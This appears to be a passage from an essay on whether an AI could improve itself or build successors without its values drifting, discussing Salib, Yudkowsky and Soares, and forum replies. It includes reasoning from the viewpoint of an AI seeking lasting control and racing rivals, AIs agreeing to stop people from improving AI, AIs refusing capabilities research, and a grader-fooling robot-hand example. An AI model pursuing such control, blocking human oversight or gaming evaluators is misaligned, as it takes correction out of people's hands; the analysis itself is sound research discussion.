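Critics think an AI could make progress without first solving the whole problem. The commenter who pointed out that an AI can run its own training process expects such an AI to find many fairly easy ways to improve itself without changing its character too much. The methods that created the AI will be roughly the best available at the time, so variations on them should produce capable AIs that resemble it.

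An AI could make a small change, test the result, and undo the change if something went wrong. Salib replied to a similar suggestion on the Alignment Forum that the changed AI would not want to go back, because it would want to protect its new goals. This problem is serious for an AI that modifies itself directly, but less so for one that modifies an isolated copy and decides for itself whether to release it. But isolation becomes less secure as the copy becomes more capable than the AI guarding it, which is a reason to take small steps.

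*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a similar case for AIs that follow human instructions. Each generation only has to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, and brings more ability to the task than the previous generation did. It might also invent better tools for interpreting neural networks, which could be easier for an AI whose successor "thinks" in a similar way.

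A commenter objects that this works only if the overseer can tell good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't see the difference. An AI that misjudged its successor in the same way would pass the error on to every later generation.

Small risks also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on its values intact. The chance that they survive fifty generations is

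0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

Gradual drift would be hard to notice if each AI compared its successor only with itself. If each successor disagreed with its predecessor in 1 percent of decisions, the thirtieth could disagree with the original in up to 30 percent, even though every comparison had looked fine. It would be better to keep the original and compare every successor with it, as long as the original can still understand the decisions.

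Researchers have begun to measure such changes. *SAHOO* (2026) combines several statistical measures of drift across rounds of self-improvement and penalizes changes that violate specified constraints. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, idealized agents in mathematical models can preserve their goals under certain conditions, but in experiments alignment can shift over a limited number of updates. It is still unclear how well safeguards would work over a much longer series of updates.

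An AI might also accept some drift. Suppose it can achieve 1 unit of what it values by staying as it is, 10 units through a successor that shares its values, and nothing through one that doesn't. It should then build the successor if it is more than 10 percent confident that the successor will share them. If the AI would lose little by waiting, Salib could reply that it would do better still to wait until it was almost certain, but a rival could make it lose a lot by waiting.

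In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) asked how an AI could improve itself without changing its goals. Josh Snider replied that if AIs become able to do this work, their makers will have them do it, and added that earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT had already helped to create later ones. Another participant, faul_sname, illustrated the danger from rivals by imagining 100 AIs, of which 99 refuse to build a successor that might not advance their goals. The remaining AI builds one because it either doesn't care about its successor's goals or wrongly believes they will match its own.

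An AI with a confident but confabulated account of its values could easily be the one that complies. Competition would then favour AIs that are wrong about themselves over AIs that recognize their ignorance. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* acknowledges that companies could respond to a refusal by trying again until an AI complied, which might add to this pressure.

KvmanThinking doubted that an AI could have goals and not care whether its successor shared them. faul_sname replied that an ordinary AI agent told to make code run faster would probably test the code carefully, but would be very unlikely to consider whether the code might one day help train a competitor. Salib excludes such systems from his argument because they don't act on goals of their own. He argues that the first AIs that do act on their own goals and can improve themselves may be few enough to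 agree not to improve themselves, and might also stop people from improving AIs. That is possible, but his prediction then depends on nearly all of them joining the agreement, not just on each being cautious.

An AI that wants lasting control therefore has to weigh how fast to improve itself. A less careful rival may overtake it if it moves too slowly, but if it moves too fast, its successors may use that control for something else. The commenter on self-improvement thinks a lead of a few months might be enough for an AI to improve itself carefully and still stay ahead.

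### A successor that is easy to read

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Salib that today's AIs understand their weights no better than we understand our neurons. But they think AIs may learn to read and edit their own weights, and they suggest that an AI might also work out how to build a different kind of AI that is much easier to understand.

A more comprehensible successor would be easier to verify, because the original could read the successor's goals directly. But the original would still have to choose those goals, and a mistaken description of them could do more damage here than in ordinary training. A successor trained partly on the original's past decisions might pick up the original's fondness for visible results even if the description left it out, whereas a successor with explicit goals would follow only the description. The original would therefore have to study its own choices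 thoroughly before writing the description.

The charity's AI might discover its fondness for visible results and choose to get rid of it. In another discussion on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would use its current preferences to decide which preferences to keep, as people do. They add that small differences early in this process could lead to very different outcomes, and compare this to adults who trace their whole philosophy of life to one thought they had at about age six. An AI's early mistake about its own preferences could have a similar effect, since each change it made would influence how it judged the next.

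They expect an AI that keeps modifying itself to eventually reach a *reflective equilibrium*, in which its core preferences hardly change. Self-verification should then be much easier, because the AI would be comparing each successor with a stable standard that it could read. But this would not reveal a mistake made before the standard settled. The AI might keep control through any number of successors and check each one correctly, while serving values that the original AI never had.
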